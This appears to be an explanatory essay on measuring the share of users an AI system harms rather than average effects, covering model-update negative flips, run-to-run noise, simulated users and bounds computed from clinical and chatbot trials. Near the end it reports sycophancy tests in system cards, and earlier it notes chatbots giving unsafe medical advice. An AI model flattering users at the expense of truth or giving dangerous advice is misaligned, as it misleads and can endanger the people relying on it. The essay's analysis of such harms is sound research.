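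For example, the earlier drug raises survival from 70% to 82% and scores between −6 and +12 per 100 patients when harm counts double. If the hospital gives the drug to a fraction q of patients, it loses up to 6q if the true score is negative and up to 12(1 − q) if it is positive. These two maximum losses are equal when q is 2/3. The largest possible loss is then 4, compared with 6 if everybody gets the drug and 12 if nobody does. If the hospital chose the two thirds by lottery, it still would not learn whether the score is negative or positive, because the lottery would only repeat the trial.

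A Bayesian decision-maker would instead assign a probability to each possible share harmed and use the average. Here the hospital would adopt the drug if it expected the share harmed to be below 12%. But further trials of the same kind could not show whether the probabilities the hospital assigned to values inside the range were right.

Cui concludes in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) that a decision rule can be optimal only relative to a chosen criterion. When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their rules to the use of heart catheters in intensive care, the recommendations varied substantially with the weight on harm and the standard of comparison.

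Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, limit harm instead of weighting it. They look for the most beneficial policy for which the upper bound on the share harmed stays below a set threshold. They would prefer a policy that helps 15% of patients and harms nobody to one that helps 50% and harms 30%, even though the second gives 5 more patients in every 100 a good outcome.

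A limit on the share of users harmed is easy to state and check, but because it applies to the upper bound on that share, it can block a harmless system and let through a harmful one.

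## What running two systems on the same prompts reveals

An AI company can give the same question to two models and keep both answers, whereas a hospital cannot treat one patient both with and without a drug. However, having both answers reveals how each would affect the same user only in special cases. If evaluators knew both outcomes for every user, they could count the people an update harms without using bounds or assuming correlations. The choice between the three positions therefore depends on how far running both models supplies the missing outcome.

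### Both answers to the same question

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, to the language model Qwen2.5 and its successor Qwen3. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, but Qwen3 got 365 questions wrong that Qwen2.5 had got right. It therefore must have got 428 questions right that Qwen2.5 had got wrong, give or take one because the paper rounds the gain.

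| | Qwen2.5 right | Qwen2.5 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 right** | 880 | 428 | 1,308 |
| **Qwen3 wrong** | 365 | 1,327 | 1,692 |
| **Total** | 1,245 | 1,755 | 3,000 |

The two accuracy figures alone (41.5% and 43.6%) are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 41.5% of questions going from right to wrong. Because both models answered every question, the evaluator can count 365 such questions, or 12.2%. The evaluator can also list them and look for what they have in common, which no drug trial can do with the patients it harmed.

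Engineers call a question that goes from right to wrong a negative flip, and the reverse a positive flip. Published rates are hard to compare because authors divide by different totals. The 365 negative flips are 12.2% of all questions, 29.3% of those the old model got right (the figure Sheng and Lu report), and 21.6% of the new model's errors, a ratio that *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) calls the negative flip impact.

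### Negative flips in model updates

The term "negative flip" comes from image classification. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Both labeled 78.3% of images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of images, so replacing one with the other would produce about 5.2% negative flips. The paper gives the example of photo software whose new version mislabels old photos that the previous version labeled correctly. This feels like a step backward to the user, even if the total number of mistakes has fallen.

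Yan, Xiong and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new network to imitate the old one, especially on images the old one got right. In one test, this cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of images, while the new network's error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Since the change in accuracy equals positive flips minus negative flips, the method must have prevented slightly more positive flips than negative ones. It therefore benefits only developers who give a new mistake more weight than a corrected one.

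*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024) used a related method on language models and cut negative flips by up to 40%. Later work applies the measure to other changes. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts the queries that get worse when a developer replaces a system's search component, and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits negative flips while teaching a model to decline questions it cannot answer.

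Sheng and Lu's main results cover five updates within the same model family. On MMLU-Pro, each new model got wrong between 25% and 29% of the questions the old model had answered correctly. This share ranged from 2.6% to 23.6% on school mathematics and from 5.2% to 55.2% on harder mathematics. The 55.2% comes from a Mistral update that raised accuracy on the same problems by 1.8 points. All these models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the rates may not apply to today's leading systems.

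A developer can try to prevent negative flips by sending risky requests back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested this with 10% of requests, chosen by signals that do not require knowing the right answer. For one update, rerouting repaired 29.4% of the negative flips on a programming benchmark and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. For another update, tested on school mathematics, one signal repaired 26.7% of the negative flips but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because the old model got some rerouted questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

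### Flips between two runs of one model

Some flips are due to chance rather than an update. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. *When Elo Lies* (2026) ran models three times on the same programming contests. MiniMax-M2's rating fell from 1832 on the first run to 1483 on the third because it solved different problems each time.

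Suppose the old model answers a prompt correctly with probability p0 and the new one with probability p1. If each model runs once, the chance of a negative flip is

p0 × (1 − p1)

This is the formula for the share harmed when the two outcomes are independent. Independence is a guess for people, but it holds by design for separate runs on one prompt because the runs share no randomness. If both models have a 50% chance of success, a quarter of such prompts will show a negative flip even though the chance of success has not changed.

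Repeated runs separate this noise from real regressions, which are prompts where the new model is less likely to succeed than the old one. The table shows an invented set of 1,000 prompts. For the last column, each model answers every prompt ten times, and the evaluator flags a prompt if the new model gets at least five fewer answers right than the old one.

| Type of prompt | Number | Chance of success, old and new | Negative flips, one run each | Flagged after ten runs each |
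|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 400 | 100% and 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 300 | 0% and 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain but unchanged | 200 | 50% and 50% | 50 | 4 |
| Real regressions | 40 | 90% and 10% | 32 | 40 |
| Real improvements | 60 | 10% and 90% | 1 | 0 |

With one run of each model, the evaluator would see about 83 negative flips, most of them on prompts where nothing had changed. Comparing two runs of the old model would produce 59. By averaging over ten runs of each before comparing the models, the evaluator would flag about 44 prompts and find nearly all the real regressions. The Russian roulette example requires the same averaging because its potential outcomes are stochastic.

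*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) ran models ten times on each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but accuracy improved by more than a noise threshold on 15.3% of questions and fell by more than that threshold on 12.7%. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The paper gives inconsistent counts for this pair, which put the share of questions that worsened at either 10.3% or 13.5%.

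The threshold is lenient. A difference of two right answers in ten passes it, and a model with an even chance of answering a question correctly would differ by that much between two runs about half the time. But among the questions that passed, 84% for Qwen and 71% for Llama changed by at least four right answers in ten.

Cacioli also reports that the 254 Qwen questions that worsened did not exceed the 299 that shuffling the version labels could produce. If each of the 560 changed questions had been equally likely to improve or worsen, about 280 would have worsened, and in 95% of cases no more than 299 would have. The test therefore appears to show only that worsened questions do not outnumber improved ones, and it does not establish that the 254 are noise.

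Single-run scoring often misidentified these changes. For the Llama pair, a quarter of the questions it marked as changed showed no reliable change over ten runs, and it missed 42% of the questions that did change reliably.

The single runs in that comparison, like Sheng and Lu's, had random word choice switched off. This makes an answer repeatable, but it may still change when other settings do. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing it word by word, and found that answers to individual questions changed with technical settings such as numerical precision, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Grading can also introduce flips. In a check reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an AI judge made 82 judgments twice and gave the same verdict both times on only 71.

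### Why a flipped answer is not a harmed user

The 12.2% in the Qwen example is a share of questions, and the share of users who lose could be quite different. If each user asks 100 questions drawn at random from the benchmark, nearly all of them lose some right answers and gain others, and about 31% end up with fewer right answers than before. If each user asks 1,000, about 9% do. The result also depends on what people ask. Cacioli found that answers to law questions got worse more often than they improved under Qwen3, as did answers to physics questions under Llama 3.1. A user who asks only about law may therefore lose from an update that helps most others.

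People also adapt to a model's mistakes. Suppose a user knows that the old model always gets tax deadlines wrong, and looks them up elsewhere. The new model gets 90 out of 100 right, so the user comes to trust it and stops checking. The update produces 90 positive flips and no negative ones, but the user now acts on 10 wrong deadlines instead of none. Echterhoff and colleagues make a similar point about users' coping strategies, and argue that when an update cannot correct one of the old model's wrong answers, it should preferably leave that answer unchanged.

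In a conversation, only the first prompt is the same for both models, because what the user writes next depends on the reply. If an evaluator replays a recorded conversation through the new model, it answers messages that the user wrote in response to the old one. Over weeks of use, the two versions could also lead the same person to learn different things and make different decisions. Each user has only one version during those weeks, so the potential outcome under the other is again unobserved.

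Running both systems is enough when the output is itself the outcome. If a bank lets a model approve or reject loans automatically, it can run two models on every application and count the applicants whom only the new model rejects. But the bank cannot observe whether those applicants would have been better off with the loan.

### Win rates and random pairs

Developers often compare models by showing raters two answers to the same prompt and asking which they prefer. A 60% win rate means that raters preferred the new model's answer in 60% of comparisons. It doesn't show what share of users the new model makes better or worse off, because the rater is often not the person with the problem and chooses before anyone has acted on the advice. If both models give the same advice and the new one words it more pleasantly in 60 cases out of 100, it could win 60% of comparisons without changing anyone's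 outcome. A win rate also doesn't measure how much is at stake in each comparison, so a model could win 95 out of 100 on style and give ruinous advice in the other five.

Another misleading figure from trials of people is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the system does better than a randomly chosen person without it. *Semiparametric outcome regression-based estimator of Mann–Whitney-type causal effect* defines this probability using only the distribution of outcomes in each arm, so a trial can estimate it. But it is not the share of people helped, which depends on how each person's outcome with the system compares with that same person's outcome without it.

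The two can even give opposite results. This is called Hand's paradox, after the statistician David Hand, and it can occur with as few as three people.

| | Score without the system | Score with the system | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Second person | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Third person | 1 | 6 | +5 |

There are nine ways to pair a score with the system (2, 4 or 6) with a score without it (3, 5 or 1), and the score with the system is higher in six of them. A randomly chosen person with the system therefore outscores a randomly chosen person without it two thirds of the time, even though the system harms two of the three people.

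In the earlier example with normally distributed scores and an average gain of 0.3 standard deviations, a random person with the system scores higher than a random person without it 58% of the time. The share of people helped could be anywhere from 12% to 100%. It equals 58% if each person's scores with and without the system are independent, so anyone who reads 58% as the share helped is implicitly assuming independence.

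*High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) defines the two probabilities separately for this reason. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (2025) warns that comparing every treated patient with every untreated one estimates a different quantity from comparing patients with similar characteristics. It adds that the two comparisons may lead to different treatment recommendations. Comparing similar patients comes closer to the individual effect, but it still pairs the outcomes of different people.

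### Simulated users

Developers can also replace people with simulated users. They instruct a language model to play a character, such as a 30-year-old man, have him talk to each version of a system, and ask how satisfied he is. Because the character can start afresh with each version, subtracting one rating from the other seems to give an individual effect.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two conversations may not involve the same person. A language model fills in whatever its instructions leave open. It may play the 30-year-old as a serious athlete if a health coach talks about exercise in technical terms, and as somebody less active if the coach talks in general terms. Lin and colleagues call this user drift. In a real trial, the choice of coach could not change what the participant was like at the start.

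Suppose athletes rate any coach 4 out of 5 and other men rate any coach 2, so neither coach is better for anybody. If 80% of the simulated men are athletes in conversations with the technical coach and 40% are in conversations with the general one, the average ratings are 3.6 and 2.8. If the model fills in whether the man is an athlete independently in each conversation, the technical coach appears to help 48% of users and harm 8%, though both true figures are zero.

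Removing the drift would correct the average but not necessarily the share harmed. If half of the simulated men were athletes with either coach, the average effect would correctly be zero. But a quarter of the pairs would still combine an athlete who had the general coach with a non-athlete who had the technical one, and the technical coach would appear to harm them. A short description fits many possible people, so the difference between the two ratings measures the effect on an individual only if every trait that matters is the same in both conversations.

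To detect drift, Lin and colleagues asked simulated users about things the intervention could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship, and compared the answers between conditions. The answers differed in an opinion survey and in conversations about books and films, although two older models showed very little drift in the film test. Having the simulated users supply more details about themselves, and keeping those details the same in both conditions, reduced drift for many models but not all. Questions closely related to the topic worked better than general traits such as income and region, which sometimes increased drift.

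Even a simulated user who stays the same may not respond as a real person would. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren warn in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) that such simulations tend to recover effects on the language model's own outputs rather than on people. In data from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments, raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Adjusting the outputs to match human results closed the gap. Persson et al. also recommend averaging several simulated responses per person to reduce noise.

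Realistic responses do not guarantee accurate effects either. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes and behavior. Three language models predicted people's responses almost as well as simple regressions did, but their errors on the average effects were about twice as large. In Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, simulated answers to a Bank of England survey matched the overall distribution quite well but matched individual respondents only weakly. Both studies used older models, and newer ones may do better.

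The share harmed would be hard to check even with better models. Persson and colleagues could adjust the simulated average because human experiments had measured the true one. An ordinary trial gives only bounds on the share harmed, so all it could do is reject a simulated figure that falls outside them.

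## What the bounds show in trials of AI systems

The dispute over the share harmed would matter much less if trials gave narrow bounds. If a trial showed that a chatbot harms between 1% and 3% of users, few people would see a need to assume a correlation to get a single figure. A hospital that gives extra weight to harm would usually make the same decision at either end of that range. Heckman and colleagues, and later Djebbari and Smith, found the bounds uninformative for social programs. In trials of AI systems, the bounds range from nearly useless to fairly precise, depending mainly on how common the bad outcome is and what the control group did.

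The ranges below are new calculations from each arm's published results and were not reported in the trials. They use the formulas for success rates and scores, and they ignore sampling error unless noted.

### More cancers found, and perhaps different ones

The largest of these trials took place in Sweden's breast-screening program. In 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. With AI, an image-analysis system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

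Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The results favour AI on average, and Gommers and colleagues call them "consistently favourable". Given these two rates, the share of all cancers that the AI-supported procedure missed but two unaided radiologists would have found could be anywhere from 0% to 19.5%. The share that it found but they would have missed is between 6.7% and 26.2%. At the upper end of both ranges, the radiologists would have found every cancer missed with AI.

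The trial cannot show where in these ranges the true values fall, because each woman was in only one arm. AI could plausibly cause a cancer to be missed by wrongly rating a mammogram as low-risk, because only one radiologist would then read it, and a second might have noticed the tumor. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), an interim analysis found that AI cut the reading workload by 44%, so many mammograms in the AI arm did not get a second reading.

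The 19.5% is also less exact than it looks. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it, according to ecancer. The two arms were almost the same size, so about the same number of women in each should have had cancer when they were screened. But the trial counted a cancer only if screening found it or doctors diagnosed it within about two years. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm, while only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of this gap, but some of the extra cancers would probably have stayed undiagnosed for two years under standard screening. The detection rates in the two arms therefore describe somewhat different sets of cancers.

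Counting all the women screened avoids this problem. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, affected 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. If these rates are exact, AI-supported screening led to an interval cancer in at most 1.55 women per 1,000 who would not otherwise have had one, and spared between 0.21 and 1.76 women per 1,000 from having one. But the difference between the arms could be due to chance, so AI may not have spared anyone an interval cancer.

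False alarms could affect more women. In each trial arm, about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm. AI might not have changed who got one, or it might have caused false alarms for 1.5% of these women and spared a different 1.5%.

Dividing the results by breast density does little to lower the overall limit of 19.5%. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hard to read, detection was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it. Up to 28.9% of the cancers in this group could therefore be ones that only the standard procedure would have found. The overall limit would fall only if the two detection rates added up to less than 100% in some density group, and even in this group they add up to 131.1%.

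Researchers could remove much of this uncertainty by having separate teams read the same mammograms, one with AI and one without, and listing the cancers that only one procedure found. This is possible because a mammogram, like a prompt, can go through both procedures.

### What a fall in severe symptoms rules out

Some people worry that a mental health chatbot could make a few users much worse while helping most. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) tested Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI chatbot trained on cognitive behavioral therapy with exercises and a mood diary. They recruited 1,964 women in Mexico with at least mild distress and ran the trial between April and December 2025. A random half got free access immediately, and the other half got it only after six months. Over those six months, access improved an index of mental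 health by 0.29 standard deviations.

Angelucci and colleagues report "no evidence of harm". They could not see what the chatbot told anyone, so they looked for harm by comparing the two groups' outcome distributions. The table shows their results for depression, pooled from surveys after one, two and six months.

| Depression | Without the app | With the app |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 16.0% |
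| Mild | 27.8% | 33.5% |
| Moderate | 29.7% | 27.2% |
| High | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Severe | 10.0% | 7.5% |

The whole distribution is better with the app. The fall in severe cases shows that the app kept at least as many women out of severe depression as it pushed into it, and that it pushed at most 7.5% of women into it.

But all the severely depressed women in the app group might have had milder symptoms without the app. The app would then have caused severe depression in 7.5% of women and prevented it in a different 10%, and the table would be the same. At the other extreme, the app could have caused no severe depression and prevented it in 2.5% of women.

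The range depends heavily on where an evaluator draws the line between a good outcome and a bad one.

| Bad outcome | Without the app | With the app | Share harmed | Share helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe depression | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0% to 7.5% | 2.5% to 10.0% |
| Severe anxiety | 16.1% | 14.0% | 0% to 14.0% | 2.1% to 16.1% |
| At least moderate anxiety | 42.6% | 34.0% | 0% to 34.0% | 8.6% to 42.6% |
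| At least moderate depression | 62.7% | 50.5% | 0% to 37.3% | 12.2% to 49.5% |

If moving to any worse band of depression counts as harm, the app could have harmed up to 60% of the women. The average gain on the overall index is almost the same as the 0.3 standard deviations in the earlier example. If scores were normally distributed with the same spread with and without the app, up to 88% of women could have scored lower with it, mostly by small amounts.

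Usage records lower that last figure slightly. About 13% of the women offered the app never downloaded it, and 5% of those who downloaded it never used it. If the app had no effect on women who never used it, it can have harmed at most 83% of the group.

Depression fell on average among women who began the trial with mild, moderate or severe distress. Angelucci and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate the average effect for each type of woman, and every estimated effect was beneficial. These results suggest that the app doesn't make any recognizable group worse on average, but they leave the lower bound on the share harmed at zero.

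More detailed records might not lower the 7.5% limit either, unless they identified a group in which about half or more of the women are severely depressed.

Access to the app also raised the share of women who had seen a psychologist in the past month by 5.2 percentage points, from 15% in the control group. The trial therefore measures the combined effect of offering the app and any change in therapy that results. If the app discouraged a woman from seeking therapy and her symptoms were worse as a result, she would count as harmed.

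### A rare outcome in Kenyan clinics

When bad outcomes are rare in both arms, even the largest possible share of people harmed is small. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, treat most patients there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to use the clinics' electronic records with or without a language model that commented on their notes and suggested changes.

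The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.17%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.02%). Taken at face value, these totals mean AI caused treatment to fail for between 0.15% and 2.17% of patients.

The lower end is weak evidence of harm. The trial randomized officers instead of patients, and the two patient groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the AI group. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. A lower bound above zero proves harm only if the two groups are comparable, and here the adjustment reverses the sign of the difference.

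The upper bound is more reliable because it depends only on how often treatment failed with AI. The estimate is 2.2%, but allowing for chance it might be 2.6%, or slightly more because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. A health service that would accept harm to 5% of patients in return for better care overall could adopt the system without knowing anything about the joint distribution, but one that would accept harm to only 1% would first need to know something about it.

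The limit is lower still for hospitalizations and deaths, which affected 14 patients with AI and 17 without it. AI can therefore have caused one of these outcomes in at most 3 patients per 1,000. Independent reviewers examined these cases and found no causal link to the AI. Their review adds information that the totals lack, but they had to judge how each patient would have fared with an unaided officer, which nobody observed.

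The trial's summary says that AI assistance "was safe", but the discussion section warns that the lack of a difference between groups "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence". According to the bounds, AI made treatment fail for somewhere between almost no patients and about one in 45.

The study also had experts review 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the system's most serious alerts, and they judged 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. That is about twice the largest possible share of patients for whom AI made treatment fail, but these alerts are a selected sample, and officers fully followed the advice in fewer than one case in five.

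### When AI lowers the success rate

In a British study of medical self-assessment, people did worse with AI on average, so the totals alone prove harm. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people to imagine having the symptoms described in a short scenario, name the conditions that might explain them, and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever method they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

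People with a language model named at least one relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of attempts. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of success. If the success rate with AI was one third, the odds were 0.5 with AI and 0.88 without it, so the control group's success rate was about 47%.

AI access harmed people in between 13.5% and 47% of attempts, where harm means failing to name a relevant condition they would have named without it. With sampling error, the lower bound could be anywhere from about 9% to 18%. AI may also have helped in up to a third of attempts. These are shares of attempts because most participants worked through two scenarios.

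The lower figure requires no assumption about correlation, and it holds even if the result of each attempt depends partly on chance. Bean and colleagues describe two users who sent very similar messages about the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One user received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care. If we compare each person's chance of success instead of a single result, the average chance still falls by 13.5 percentage points. Nobody's chance can fall by more than 100 points, so it must fall in at least 13.5% of attempts.

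When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with people, they mentioned one in only about two thirds to three quarters of cases, and users often left it out of their final answer. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. A benchmark error rate of about 5% would have been a very poor guide to the share of users harmed.

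The result does not show that chatbots damage people's health, because the participants were not ill. They chose the right course of action about 43% of the time whether or not they had a language model. For that decision, which matters more to a patient than naming the condition, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0% to about 43%. The control group used search engines, and the same chatbots might have harmed fewer people compared with having no help at all. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the 13.5% figure should not be applied to them.

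A large benefit from AI can limit how much harm is possible. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 students, half of whom could use a language model. Students with the model gave the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The model can only have harmed the answers that were wrong, so it harmed at most 22.5% of them all.

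In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students made the correct diagnosis with the model and none did without it. The range therefore narrows to a single number, which rarely happens with real data. On these figures, the model harmed nobody and helped 85.3% of students. But the control group had only 34 students, so the true success rate without the model could be as high as about 10%. Allowing for chance, the share harmed could therefore also be as high as about 10%.

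Treating this case separately also narrows the overall range, as separating experts from beginners did earlier. The published percentages fit 102 answers per group, or three from each student. On that count, the group with the model gave 23 wrong answers, five of them on the blood-vessel case, where the model cannot have caused the errors. That leaves at most 18 harmed answers out of 102, which lowers the upper bound from 22.5% to 17.6%.

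### Studies that cannot compare AI with no AI

Several well-known studies of chatbots and well-being provide little evidence about the share of people harmed by using a chatbot, because all the participants used one or because participants were not randomly assigned.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,302 people in the UK in July 2025. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. The control group talked to a chatbot about hobbies instead. Two to three weeks later, the groups' well-being had changed by about the same amount.

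Luettgau and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and a mental health company, recognized that an average could hide harm to individuals. They therefore counted the people whose answers to short questionnaires on depression and anxiety got clearly worse or crossed a clinical threshold. About 6% to 8% of people in every condition met one of these criteria, and the researchers concluded that there was "no evidence of widespread harm in typical users".

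This analysis is more informative than a comparison of average scores, but it still compares totals. A person whose mood worsened over the two weeks might have felt just as bad, or worse, after talking about hobbies. Talking about personal problems could have caused none of these deteriorations or nearly all of them, so the share harmed on each measure is between 0% and about 8%. If it caused nearly all of them, it must also have prevented about as many in other people.

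One result does prove some harm, if it is real. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed personal problems felt worse on average than those who had discussed hobbies, so the topic must have made at least some of them feel worse. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

The trial cannot show how either group would have fared without a chatbot. Even the hobby conversations contained advice, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed it, compared with 75.6% of the other group. The researchers also added a filter for potentially harmful messages, which blocked 0.09% of the chatbot's messages. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of the blocked messages. A chatbot without the filter might harm more people than this one did.

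The same limitation applies to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomized whether people typed or spoke to it, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any topic. They labeled text conversations and free choice of topic as "control" conditions, but people in both used the chatbot.

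Participants were slightly less lonely after the four weeks, but they also socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that without a group that used no chatbot, holidays or the season could explain both changes. Researchers therefore cannot calculate bounds on the share of people whom chatbot use made lonelier.

People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer conversations instead of the other way round. The comparisons between voice and text have a related problem, because the researchers adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot, and people who used voice spent longer with it.

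Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, compared people who used AI often with people who used it less often or not at all. They had no trial, so they analyzed survey data from 2024 and early 2025 as if frequent AI use had been a treatment. This approach assumes that recorded characteristics account for all relevant differences between the two groups. Of 19,099 adults in the first survey, 3,109 returned for the follow-up.

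Frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on a 27-point depression scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. The researchers concluded that AI is "unlikely to cause increased depressive symptoms among most US adults", but that they could not rule out harm to vulnerable people.

The warning about vulnerable people is well founded. If AI use raised the depression scores of one person in 20 by 10 points and affected nobody else, the average would rise by 0.5 points, which is inside the confidence interval. A 10-point rise is enough to move someone from mild to moderately severe depression.

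The statement about "most" adults is a claim about the share harmed, so it goes further than the data. If the two groups had identical distributions of scores, the largest possible share harmed would be 100% minus the share of people with the most common score. For example, if 15% of people scored zero and no other score was as common, AI could have harmed up to 85% by raising their scores, most of them slightly, while greatly lowering the scores of the other 15%. An average effect close to zero does not rule out this arrangement, though it is far-fetched.

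Perlis and colleagues also tested whether the effect of AI differed between types of people and found no significant evidence that it did. Such a test compares group averages, so it cannot detect harm to some people within a group.

### Where the range was informative

The table lists the bounds from the randomized trials. In the British advice trial, "without AI" means a conversation with the chatbot about hobbies.

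| Trial and date of data or models | Bad outcome | Without AI | With AI | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish mammography, 2021–22 | Cancer missed at screening | 26.2% | 19.5% | 0% to 19.5% of cancers |
| Swedish mammography, 2021–22 | Interval cancer | 0.176% | 0.155% | 0% to 0.155% |
| Mexican app, 2025 | Severe depression | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0% to 7.5% |
| Mexican app, 2025 | At least moderate depression | 62.7% | 50.5% | 0% to 37.3% |
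| Kenyan clinics, 2025 | Treatment failure | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0% to 2.2% |
| British self-assessment, 2024 models | No relevant condition named | about 53% | about 67% | about 13.5% to 47% of attempts |
| Rheumatology students | Wrong diagnosis | 67.6% | 22.5% | 0% to 17.6% of answers |
| British personal advice, 2025 | Clear worsening of symptoms | 6–8% | 6–8% | 0% to about 8% |
| MIT and OpenAI, GPT-4o | Greater loneliness | no such group | – | cannot be calculated |

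The bounds were most useful for rare, serious outcomes. In Kenya and in the mammography trial, they show that at most a small share of patients were harmed, without any assumption about who benefits. They were also useful in the self-assessment study, where they prove substantial harm. They were least informative about common outcomes, such as moderate depression, and about small changes in a score.

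## How evaluations could report harm alongside averages

Most of the ranges for the Swedish, Mexican and Kenyan trials can be calculated from two published rates per outcome, so the researchers could have reported them with almost no extra work. AI companies would have to change more, because the well-being figures in their recent reports mostly describe a model's replies, often to imaginary users, rather than what happened to people who received such replies.

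### What AI companies publish now

A developer usually releases a new model with a system card, which describes how the company tested it. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two sets of safeguards) covers conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user, another Claude model plays that user, and the company checks whether the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The model did so in 60% of conversations (margin of error 14 percentage points) without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model, and in 94% (margin of error 7 points) with the system prompt used on claude.ai. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, summarizes the mental health results as "comparable" to those of Claude Opus 5.

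Companies also test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. Anthropic's *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2026) plots sycophancy as relative performance, which shows which models are less sycophantic but not how often each one is. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. The update may therefore have helped users who needed to hear that a plan was bad but discouraged others whose plans were good.

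OpenAI publishes similar scores from tests for mental health and emotional reliance on ChatGPT, which it introduced in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card and grades with language models. When GPT-Live-1 replaced OpenAI's older voice model, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.84 on mental health prompts and from 0.72 to 0.91 on emotional reliance. OpenAI wrote those prompts to be difficult and warns that the scores don't represent performance across all real traffic. Its "Production Benchmarks" have the same limitation because OpenAI builds them around cases that earlier models handled badly.

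In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 70,000 out of every 100 million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. Many of them might have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT, so this is not the share of users harmed. If it were a complete count of such emergencies, it would still be an upper bound on the share of users in whom ChatGPT caused one that week. But some people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot, and a crisis may build up over months.

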